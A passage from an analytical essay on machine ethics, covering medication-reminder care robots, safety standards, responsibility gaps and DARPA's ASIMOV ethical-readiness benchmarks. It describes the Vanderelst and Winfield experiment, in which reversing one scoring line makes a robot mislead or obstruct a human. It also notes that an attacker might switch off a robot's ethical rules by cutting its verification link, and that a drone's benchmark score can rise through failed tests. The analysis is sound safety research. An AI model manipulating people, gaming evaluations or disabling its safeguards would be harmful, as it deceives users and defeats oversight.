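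In the other example, an elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Erica Neely says the answer depends on what the robot is for. A robot that only fetches things should bring the wine, since it is a tool like a mechanical grabber. If the person has agreed to have a care robot look after their health, it may have grounds to refuse. But patients can withdraw from treatment, and in palliative care the comfort of a drink may matter more than its effect on health. Neely thinks a care robot could benefit from moral reasoning because it has so many considerations to weigh.

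Some researchers even expect machines to reason better than people, because machines do not get tired or favour their own group. The critics reply that this requires a standard of moral truth, and that consistency is a benefit only if the machine is consistently right. Formosa and Ryan answer with the example of a driver who has a split second to choose between hitting a tree and hitting a child. The driver would act on instinct, whereas a self-driving car might have time to weigh moral considerations. That is an advantage, but the car can consider only what its designers have given it. Winfield concluded from his rescue experiments that it is a fallacy to think robots can resolve ethical dilemmas better than people.

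The critics also worry that people who hand moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them. Poulsen compares this worry to Socrates' fear that writing would ruin people's memories, and Neely points out that owning a calculator doesn't stop her doing arithmetic. These replies are too general to settle the matter for hospitals. If a robot decides which patients' refusals to report, a nurse would get less practice in judging when to leave a patient alone.

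Finally, building moral machines might teach people about ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt this, because emotion, evolution and irrelevant details of a situation influence human moral judgement, and a programmed theory leaves them out. Formosa and Ryan cite MedEthEx, whose developers say it revealed a principle that nobody had stated before. This is a reason to do the research, but researchers can learn from a machine in a laboratory without a hospital using it.

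### A safety standard for care robots

The International Organization for Standardization's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), or ISO 13482, shows what the safety approach involves. It covers mobile servant robots, robots that assist people physically and robots that carry them, and sets requirements for inherently safe design, protective measures and information for users. A manufacturer might round off a robot's edges, add a sensor that stops it near people, and warn in the manual against using it on stairs.

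In June 2026, the 2014 edition was still current, and a final draft of its replacement, ISO's *Robotics*, was awaiting approval. The new edition covers service robots in personal and commercial use.

According to *Robots and robotic devices*, a summary from ANSI, the American standards body, ISO's 2014 standard aims to eliminate hazards or reduce their risks to an acceptable level. It also covers pets and property where appropriate. Deciding what risk is acceptable is a moral choice, and people make it before the robot goes to work. ISS, Serbia's standards body, notes that no exhaustive, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury from collisions existed when ISO published the standard. Someone designing a robot to help frail patients therefore had to judge how hard it could bump into them.

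The standard is less useful for a robot that handles medicine. StandICT.eu says it covers personal care robots in non-medical applications, so such a robot may fall outside it. Reducing hazards is also a different task from deciding which risks a patient may choose to take. A robot with rounded edges and excellent sensors could still report every tablet a patient refuses, or never report a refusal at all.

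### Whether a medication robot can avoid the choice

A patient has refused his tablet, and the robot must either respect his refusal or report it. Its designers can spare it from moral reasoning in several ways:

| Design | What happens after a refusal | Who makes the moral choice |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | Nobody hears about it | Whoever chose a device that cannot report |
| Automatic report | The nurse hears about every missed dose | The designer or hospital |
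| Standing instruction | The robot does what the patient asked for when he moved in | The patient, within limits set by staff |
| Learned principle, as in EthEl | The robot weighs harm, benefit and autonomy | The ethicists who judged the training cases, with the robot applying their judgement |

The robot doesn't have to reason morally in the first three designs, but in each one the designer has already answered the moral question. With the alarm, a confused patient can miss his heart medicine, and the automatic report goes to the nurse even when a patient just didn't want a mild painkiller.

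A simple rule may sometimes work as well as the learned principle. In the earlier example of a dose due at 10:00, EthEl's principle led the robot to remind the patient again at 14:00 and email the carer if he still refused. A doctor could get the same result by setting a timer for four hours. The principle becomes more useful when there are many medicines and the risks change in ways that staff cannot easily predict.

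The standing instruction seems best for a patient who can make his own decisions, because it lets him decide who hears about them. But the robot must tell a refusal from sleep or confusion, and nobody checks that judgement before the robot acts. It is still making a moral decision, in the modest sense that applied to Bendel's vacuum cleaner.

### The shell game

A robot that can help people by predicting what they will do can also use its predictions against them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) imagined a robot called Walter whose owner is playing a shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups. Walter has X-ray vision and points to the right cup.

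They built a version of this with two Nao humanoids, one of which stood in for the human. The arena had two buttons, and only the assistant robot knew which was correct. About once a second, the assistant inferred which button the stand-in was heading for from its direction. It then predicted the results of five possible actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing to either button. It assumed the stand-in would follow its advice.

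The robot scored each outcome with the formula from the two-table experiments, using the distance from the wrong button instead of the dangerous table. Call the stand-in's score *h* and the robot's own score *r*. Changing one line of code produced three different robots:

| Robot | Value it maximised | Stand-in heading for the correct button | Stand-in heading for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
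| Ethical | *h* | Did nothing | Pointed to the correct button, and the stand-in switched |
| Competitive | *r* | Went to the correct button and blocked the stand-in | Went to the correct button and let the stand-in lose |
| Aggressive | −*h* | Pointed to the wrong button, and the stand-in switched | Did nothing |

If the buttons are at least a metre apart, the formula gives about 0.08 for ending on the wrong button and almost 1 for ending on the correct one. When the stand-in was heading for the wrong button, the ethical robot pointed to the correct one because that would raise the score to almost 1. The aggressive robot's formula had a minus sign in front, which changed the scores to about −0.08 and almost −1. The wrong button now had the higher score, so the robot let the stand-in carry on.

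In 2015, Winfield wrote in the Robohub article that explicit ethical agents had "huge potential for good". In 2016, he and Vanderelst still advocated ethical robots, but concluded that engineers could not prevent misuse without regulation and legislation. They were more pessimistic in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), concluding that even with strong governance, the risks raised "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

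The 2018 version describes three dangers. A manufacturer might add behaviour that exploits vulnerable users, a user or technician might choose bad settings, or an attacker might hack the ethical rules. One possible defence is for the robot to verify its rules with a secure server. In the 2016 version, a robot that failed this check would shut down, but in the 2018 version it would keep running without its ethical rules. An attacker might therefore be able to turn the rules off just by cutting the connection.

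Most of the experiment's lesson applies to any robot that models people. The competitive and aggressive robots needed information about which button was correct, and the ability to predict and influence the stand-in's behaviour. A robot that could only detect obstacles would have lacked the information to cheat. A shop robot with no ethical layer, however, could predict which product a customer would buy and steer her towards a worse one.

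Vanderelst and Winfield also worry that explicit ethics gives an attacker an easy target, because it puts control of the robot's behaviour into a small number of rules. They think turning a robot without explicit ethics into a weapon would be far harder. This is plausible for their design, but the experiment did not include such a robot for comparison. Other robots that choose actions by maximising a score also have a line of code that someone could reverse. The experiment showed that a small change is enough, but the researchers had full access to the program, so it did not show how easily an outsider could make that change.

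Limiting a robot's actions reduces the damage an attacker can do, but does not eliminate it. If an attacker reversed a reminder robot's scores, the robot could stay silent when a missed dose was dangerous. A separate alarm for missed doses, which the robot could not turn off, would be a sensible precaution.

### Who answers for a machine's mistakes

If a robot fails to report a refusal and the patient dies, his family will want to know who is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine learns, there may be no good answer. He called this the *responsibility gap*. Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Put together, their reasoning is roughly:

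1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. Designers and users cannot do this for a machine that learns or makes its own choices.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for what it does.
5. It is wrong to fight a war with a weapon if nobody is responsible for the deaths it causes.
6. Therefore, it is wrong to use such weapons.

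The first premise requires too much control. Formosa and Ryan cite Sven Nyholm's comparison with dog owners, who can be legally and even morally responsible for what their dogs do without fully controlling them. Similarly, a hospital may not know which refusal its robot will mishandle, but it can estimate from tests roughly how many, and the patient's family can ask it to justify accepting that error rate. This reply doesn't cover a kind of mistake that nobody had reason to expect.

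The strength of the second premise depends on the machine. When the rehabilitation robot encourages a patient in pain, it does so because someone put the clauses of its rule in a certain order. The designers could have predicted this, and restricting the domain makes such predictions easier. The premise is more convincing for a robot whose behaviour comes from a large learned model or changes as it works.

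Arkin's responsibility advisor assigns responsibility by having an operator type their name before a mission. On Sparrow's argument, this could be unfair, because typing a name gives the operator no more control over what the weapon chooses. But the operator chose to launch it, a commander chose the area and the target's importance, and designers chose the level of certainty required before it fired. Each of them can be held responsible for that choice, even if none of them chose the particular person who died.

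Philosophers disagree about the third premise. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* challenges the common view that robots cannot be responsible in the way adults are, while *Moral zombies* argues that behaving like a moral agent is not enough to be one. The Andersons accept that their machines cannot be responsible and consider this an advantage, because they want the machines' designers and builders to be blamed for unethical behaviour. But Formosa and Ryan cite evidence that people tend to treat robots as morally responsible even when they clearly are not, a confusion that could benefit manufacturers.

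Where a gap remains, the law can assign liability beforehand. Formosa and Ryan suggest making a self-driving car's manufacturer or owner take full legal responsibility, and mention a proposal for a compulsory tax or insurance policy for all users. Either could compensate a victim's family, but neither would satisfy people who want a particular person punished, a problem Danaher calls the *retribution gap*. If everyone involved took proper care, though, perhaps nobody deserves punishment.

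Sparrow's fifth premise has a similar difficulty. An ordinary bomb with an undetectable defect may also kill civilians without anyone being to blame, and few people would ban bombs for that reason. Sparrow could reply that the bomb has malfunctioned, whereas an autonomous weapon might kill the wrong people while working as designed. But then the designers and commanders are more to blame, because they approved a design that allowed it.

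## Research programmes for safe and predictable moral machines

It is fair to blame designers and commanders for approving a bad machine only if they had some way to judge it beforehand. Some researchers want to give machines more of the abilities people use in moral decisions, so the machines cope better with the unexpected. Others want to leave the design to the manufacturer and measure how the machine behaves.

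### Adding moral abilities

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach and Allen proposed that engineers increase a machine's moral abilities along with its autonomy. Besides functional morality, a machine in unfamiliar settings might eventually need to recognise emotions and work out what people are thinking. A reminder robot might start with a fixed rule for calling the nurse and later gain software that detects fear in a patient's voice. The proposal includes no score for deciding when a machine has enough moral ability for its setting, so a hospital couldn't use it to choose between two robots.

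Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist, and Bertram Malle, a psychologist, divided *moral competence* into several abilities. A morally competent robot would know a community's norms and the words for them, judge whether an act breaks those norms, choose acts that comply and explain its choices. In 2014, the US Office of Naval Research announced $7.5 million over five years for such work at several universities. The researchers' example was a robot medic taking urgent medicine to a field hospital. On the way, it finds a marine with a broken thigh and must decide whether to stop and whether to give him a painful treatment.

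This programme also studied how people judge robots. In a 2015 experiment by Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, participants blamed a robot more than they blamed a person for failing to sacrifice one life to save several. If people hold robots to different norms, a robot that copied a good nurse exactly might still do things its patients thought wrong.

### Separating the kinds of failure

The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technology, published a list of research priorities in 2015. One question on machine ethics was how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain, expensive damage to property. The list also distinguished *verification* (whether engineers built the system right), *validity* (whether they built the right system) and *control* (whether people can still correct it once it is running). This distinction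 is useful for assessing the rehabilitation robot, whose 750 passed tests concern verification. Its encouragement of some patients who are in pain is a failure of validity, and a nurse's ability to stop it is a matter of control.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) brought together philosophers and engineers who wanted ethical requirements precise enough to verify, and machines transparent enough for regulators and accident investigators to examine. Nallur's 2020 survey found that developers often tested moral machines on well-known dilemmas, and that there was no objective way to validate them. He suggested working out the ethics of one domain at a time and having independent people validate the result. This suits a hospital, because a nurse can learn almost nothing from a robot's answer to the trolley problem about how it will respond when a patient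 refuses a tablet.

### What ASIMOV sets out to measure

DARPA, the American military's research agency, has tried to supply independent measurements for autonomous weapons through its ASIMOV programme. The programme is unrelated to the robot benchmark of the same name by Sermanet and colleagues. In its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), DARPA asked for ways to measure how ethically difficult a task is and how ready a system is to perform it. The programme pays for the tests, not for weapons or the software that controls them.

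The model is the technology readiness level, a scale from the 1970s that engineers use to describe how mature a technology is. With a similar scale for ethics, a commander might learn that a drone was ready to attack isolated vehicles but not vehicles in a town. The scores must reflect the Defense Department's five principles for AI, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Some of these principles concern people more than machines. For example, traceability depends partly on whether developers used transparent methods, which a simulated flight cannot show.

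DARPA wanted to score a weapon's ethical performance separately from its technical performance. A drone that bombs a school after mistaking it for a depot has made a technical error, but if it identified the school correctly and bombed it anyway, the error is ethical. To tell these errors apart, testers need access to information inside the software as well as its final decision. DARPA calls the access points *test ports*.

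DARPA chose weapons because it considers them the hardest case and therefore the most demanding benchmark. That is doubtful for machines in other domains. The suggested weapon tests cover target identification, expected damage and the commander's intent, but they include no situation like a competent patient refusing his medicine, so a system could score well and still be a bad carer.

The plan had two phases of 12 months each. In the first, teams would break the five principles into testable parts, build a simulator and try their benchmarks on existing software. The optional second phase would add harder scenarios, such as enemies who pretend to be civilians, and compare the simulations with data from real sensors. DARPA set these targets:

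| Measure | Meaning | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of scenarios that the benchmark can assess | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of similar trials that receive the right score | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | Number of inputs in the full benchmark divided by the number in a reduced one that works nearly as well | None | Not yet set |

A useless benchmark could meet these targets. In DARPA's worked example, 30 of 50 similar scenarios receive the same score, so repeatability is 60%. A benchmark that gave every weapon the same score would therefore reach 100%. It could also reach full coverage, because one reading of DARPA's definition counts any scenario that doesn't produce an error. Requiring the score to be correct removes the loophole, but somebody must then decide what the correct score is. DARPA planned for government testers to evaluate the benchmarks and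 for a separate group of advisers on ethics, law and society to review the results.

### Seven teams

In December 2024, DARPA announced contracts with CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales (DARPA, 2024). The announcement did not describe each team's method, but several teams have since described theirs.

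CoVar's contract was worth $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). Its software, GEARS, uses *knowledge graphs*, which are networks of linked facts. For example, a truck might be linked both to an order to destroy it and to the clinic beside it. GEARS is meant to calculate an "ethical challenge rating" from such a network. CoVar (2024) promised "a new mathematics of ethics". In April 2026, CoVar (2026) described GEARS more modestly as software for designing scenarios and evaluating dilemmas by their tensions and conflicts. Neither announcement included test results.

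Peggy Wu, a research scientist at RTX, has considered how a machine might doubt its own decisions. She told The New Republic that a system would first have to recognise that it could have done something else, and could then consider whether it should. Her team treats doubt as something like probability, and she said the computation quickly "explodes". Stenseke found the same difficulty in planning by consequences.

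Three research papers linked to Kitware, Saab and New South Wales explain their methods in more detail. None of them mentions ASIMOV, but their funding and researchers make a connection to it likely.

### A drone that ignored bystanders

In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated drone that searches an area for military equipment such as a mobile radar. DARPA funded the work, and several of the researchers are from Kitware. The simulator is Falcon, made by Duality AI, which had announced that it was working with Kitware and CoVar on ASIMOV (Duality AI, 2025).

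They broke the five principles down into 43 attributes, then into 121 behaviours and finally into 135 *observables*, which software can check from the simulation's records. One observable is whether the drone detects a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that show it. A language model turns a written scenario into settings for the simulator, and another program generates thousands of variations.

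Each observable has a difficulty of up to 100. In an example about detecting vehicles, the difficulty depends on the time of day, rain, fog and altitude. Each factor has its own rating, and the lowest rating becomes the difficulty of the test, so light rain rated 20 and thicker fog rated 30 would give a difficulty of 20. Diller and colleagues chose this rule so that a pass would not certify a drone for anything harder than the easiest condition it had faced.

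The rule is cautious, but it can give odd results. In the example, a flight in the thickest fog, at 6,000 metres and eight hours from solar noon, has a difficulty of only 10 if there is no rain, the same as a flight at noon in clear air at 500 metres. All four factors concern how hard the vehicle is to see, which is only part of what makes an attack ethically difficult. The actual trial addressed ethics more directly by varying the number of civilians and their distance, as well as concealment and the direction of approach.

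In 215 configurations, the drone classified people and vehicles well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to civilians, even in the easier configurations. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

The team wrote the drone's software for the demonstration. Its listed conditions for engaging a target were a confident detection, views from several angles and consistent labels across frames. None concerned bystanders, so the drone's failure isn't surprising. The demonstration was still a fair first test of the benchmark, which would be worthless if it had missed so large an omission. A harder test would use a drone with a fault the testers had no reason to expect.

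The scoring needs more work. REBAR gives each attribute a score, which is the lowest difficulty among the observables the drone *passed*, and a "confidence", which is the share it passed. For one attribute with observables of difficulty 30, 50 and 80, the results would be:

| Observables passed | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 30 | 100% |
| The two harder ones | 50 | 67% |
| Only the hardest | 80 | 33% |

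A drone can therefore raise its score by failing the easier tests. Diller and colleagues keep the two numbers separate so users can see this, but a commander told only that the drone scored 80 would be badly misled.

Adding results can also hide a serious failure. If all 135 observables counted equally, a drone that failed only one, about bystanders, would have a confidence above 99%. Reporting each attribute separately, as Diller and colleagues did in the trial, reduces this danger. A better safeguard would be a rule that certain failures disqualify the drone whatever its other results, much as under Arkin's governor no military advantage can outweigh a prohibition.

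### Searching for revealing cases

Saab works with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Saab, the team uses a language model to generate scenarios that put a system under gradually increasing stress. Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEED-SET*, describe a related method for finding informative test cases when each simulation is expensive:

1. The software simulates two scenarios and records measurable outcomes, such as fire damage to buildings.
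2. A language model compares the outcomes and picks the one a group of stakeholders would prefer, following a written description of their priorities.
3. One statistical model learns to predict the outcomes of untested scenarios, and another learns to predict how much the stakeholders would like those outcomes.
4. The software chooses the next two scenarios by adding up how much they would teach each model and how well the stakeholders would probably like the outcomes.

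Parashar and colleagues tried this method on power grids, firefighting drones and traffic routes, but not on weapons. Compared with other methods, it found up to twice as many of the test cases that the language model judged best according to its interpretation of the stakeholders' priorities, and it covered the range of possible scenarios 1.25 times as well. In MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems*, the researchers say a user study is still needed to see whether the scenarios help people make real decisions.

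Chuchu Fan, who led the work, told MIT News that ordinary safeguards "can only prevent the things we can imagine happening". The method partly addresses this limit by finding combinations of circumstances that nobody thought of. But it assumes that the testers already have a complete list of the outcomes that matter. If they had not listed disrespect for the dead, nothing would lead the search to pick out Arkin's funeral scenario.

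The last part of step 4 also steers the search towards outcomes the stakeholders like, which helps an operator looking for a fair way to distribute electricity. Someone looking for the conditions in which a drone kills civilians would have to reverse this preference.

### Weights that change the answer

The University of New South Wales works with Arizona State University on a project titled "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems", according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) of the University of New South Wales asked how a simulator should combine several ethical measures when it runs too many scenarios for a person to judge each one. They had Defense Department funding.

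Their example has two measures. *Force protection* approximates the military advantage of firing, and *proportionality* approximates how far ethics permits it. An autonomous weapon averages 15 and 4 on these measures in Scenario 1, and 8 and 10 in Scenario 2. The simulator multiplies each average by a weight and adds the results to decide which scenario suits the weapon better. Akay and colleagues calculated the weights in three ways, using how much each measure varied in the simulations:

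| Method | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information in each measure's variation | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Difference from an expert's estimates | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Information compared with the other measure | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |

The weapon looks better suited to Scenario 1 under two methods and to Scenario 2 under the other. The answer changes when the weight given to force protection falls below 6/13, or about 46%.

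Akay and colleagues see this as a reason to include human judgement, but their method is peculiar. Proportionality gets a weight of 0.93 because the expert's estimates for it differed most from the simulation, not because the expert thought it important. If those estimates had matched the simulation exactly, its weight would have been zero.

Using variation as a sign of importance causes another problem. Akay and colleagues say that casualties should receive less weight if they are high in every scenario, because they then don't help tell the scenarios apart. This makes sense for someone who must choose one of the scenarios, but it is dangerous for deciding whether to attack at all, since deaths would count least where they were unavoidable. Yet Akay and colleagues suggest that a weapon could use the same method to decide whether to fire.

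They also assume that acceptable measures of the ethical attributes already exist, and they leave a measure of proportionality to future work. The most important part of the problem therefore remains unsolved, because the difficulty of measuring proportionality also hindered Arkin's comparison between machines and soldiers.

### Who sets the test, and what came of it

Three of the seven contracts went to the large weapons manufacturers Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab. A philosopher from a rejected team told The New Republic that having Raytheon, now part of RTX, work out the ethics of AI weapons it would also make was like a satirical headline. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and campaigner against autonomous weapons, replied that contractors already decide such things. The conflict of interest is a reasonable concern, because a company that helps write a test can learn to build products that pass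 it. DARPA's government testers and outside advisers offer some protection, especially if they use scenarios the companies haven't seen.

T. J. Klausutis, the manager of DARPA's programme, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, told The New Republic that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. A negative result would have some value, but only if DARPA published it.

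CoVar's contract dates from October 2024, so a 24-month programme without delays would have ended around October 2026. DARPA's official programme page, *ASIMOV*, lists aims but no results and doesn't identify which teams reached the second phase. The work published so far consists of prototypes and demonstrations. It includes no readiness score for a weapon in service and no attempt by an outside team to reproduce a readiness score.

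The rules behind the benchmark are also changing. DARPA wanted the harder scenarios to include decisions that comply with Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In May 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He expected such policies to change more often. Evaluators should therefore record the policy version with each readiness score, because a drone could otherwise keep a good score under rules that no longer apply.

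### Right answers for the right reasons

A benchmark that measures a machine's conduct cannot easily show whether the machine responds to morally relevant considerations or has been lucky. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish moral *performance*, giving appropriate answers, from moral *competence*, giving them because of those considerations. A model might imitate moral reasoning from its training data. To detect this, they propose some tests that try to make the model fail and others that look for positive evidence of competence.

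Such tests carry over well to a care robot that relies on a language model. A tester could vary the patient's name and the harm from missing a dose, and check that only the harm affects whether the robot reports a refusal. The tests are much less useful for EthEl, because its developers can read the line of the principle that produced each decision. A written test would not show whether either robot had heard the patient correctly.

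Haas and colleagues also worry about moral pluralism, since people all over the world use the same language model and disagree about ethics. This is easier to manage in a restricted domain, because a hospital can state which norms its robot should follow and testers can check whether it follows them. Patients on the same ward may still want different things, though.

### Building moral reasoning or measuring conduct

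The programmes differ most in what they would count as success:

| Programme | Problem | Method | Measure of success | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallach and Allen | Designers cannot foresee every situation | Richer moral abilities as autonomy grows | Good conduct in unfamiliar settings, with no fixed score | A framework |
| Scheutz and Malle | Robots lack the abilities behind human moral judgement | Norms, moral decisions and explanations | People's judgements of what the robot does and says | Experiments and software |
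| Future of Life Institute | Capable systems may do things nobody wanted | Research on verification, validity and control | Systems that meet the right requirements and stay correctable | A research agenda |
| Charisi and colleagues | Ethics and engineering are poorly connected | Precise requirements, verification and transparency | Conduct that regulators can check | An analysis |
| Nallur | Nobody can validate moral machines objectively | Ethics for one domain at a time | Independent validation | A survey and a proposal |
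| DARPA's ASIMOV | Armed forces cannot measure ethical readiness | Scores from simulated scenarios | Coverage, repeatability and compactness | Prototype benchmarks |
| Haas and colleagues | Good answers may have bad reasons behind them | Tests that vary what matters morally | Answers that depend on relevant considerations | A roadmap |

Several of them agree that a developer's assurance is not enough. Nallur wants independent validation, Charisi and colleagues want regulators to be able to inspect a machine's conduct, and DARPA set up a separate team of government testers. Shared tests would also let buyers compare machines from different companies, which they cannot do if every developer invents its own dilemmas.

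The programmes differ on whether a machine needs moral reasoning. Wallach and Allen expect it to need more as its surroundings become less predictable, and Scheutz and Malle want it to explain itself in moral terms. DARPA's programme leaves the question open. A drone could earn a high readiness score with a simple rule against marking targets near civilians, as long as it behaved well in the tests. People who oppose building moral machines could also accept such a benchmark, because it applies equally to a machine with no moral reasoning.

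For machines that work in restricted domains, it seems better to measure conduct before deciding which abilities to build. If a fixed rule does as well as a learned principle in realistic tests, the hospital can choose the fixed rule, which is easier to check. If the rule keeps failing when patients give unexpected reasons for refusing, engineers can use the failures to identify which further ability the robot needs. Engineers who begin with a long list of human abilities may add some that the robot never needs on the ward.

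But whoever writes a benchmark faces the same moral questions as a designer. They decide what makes a situation difficult, which failures matter most and what the right action is, just as the Andersons' ethicists did when they scored cases. It is therefore important that the people selling the machine don't write the benchmark. A hospital could ask nurses and patients from another hospital to write the cases, and keep the cases secret from the manufacturer until the day of the test.
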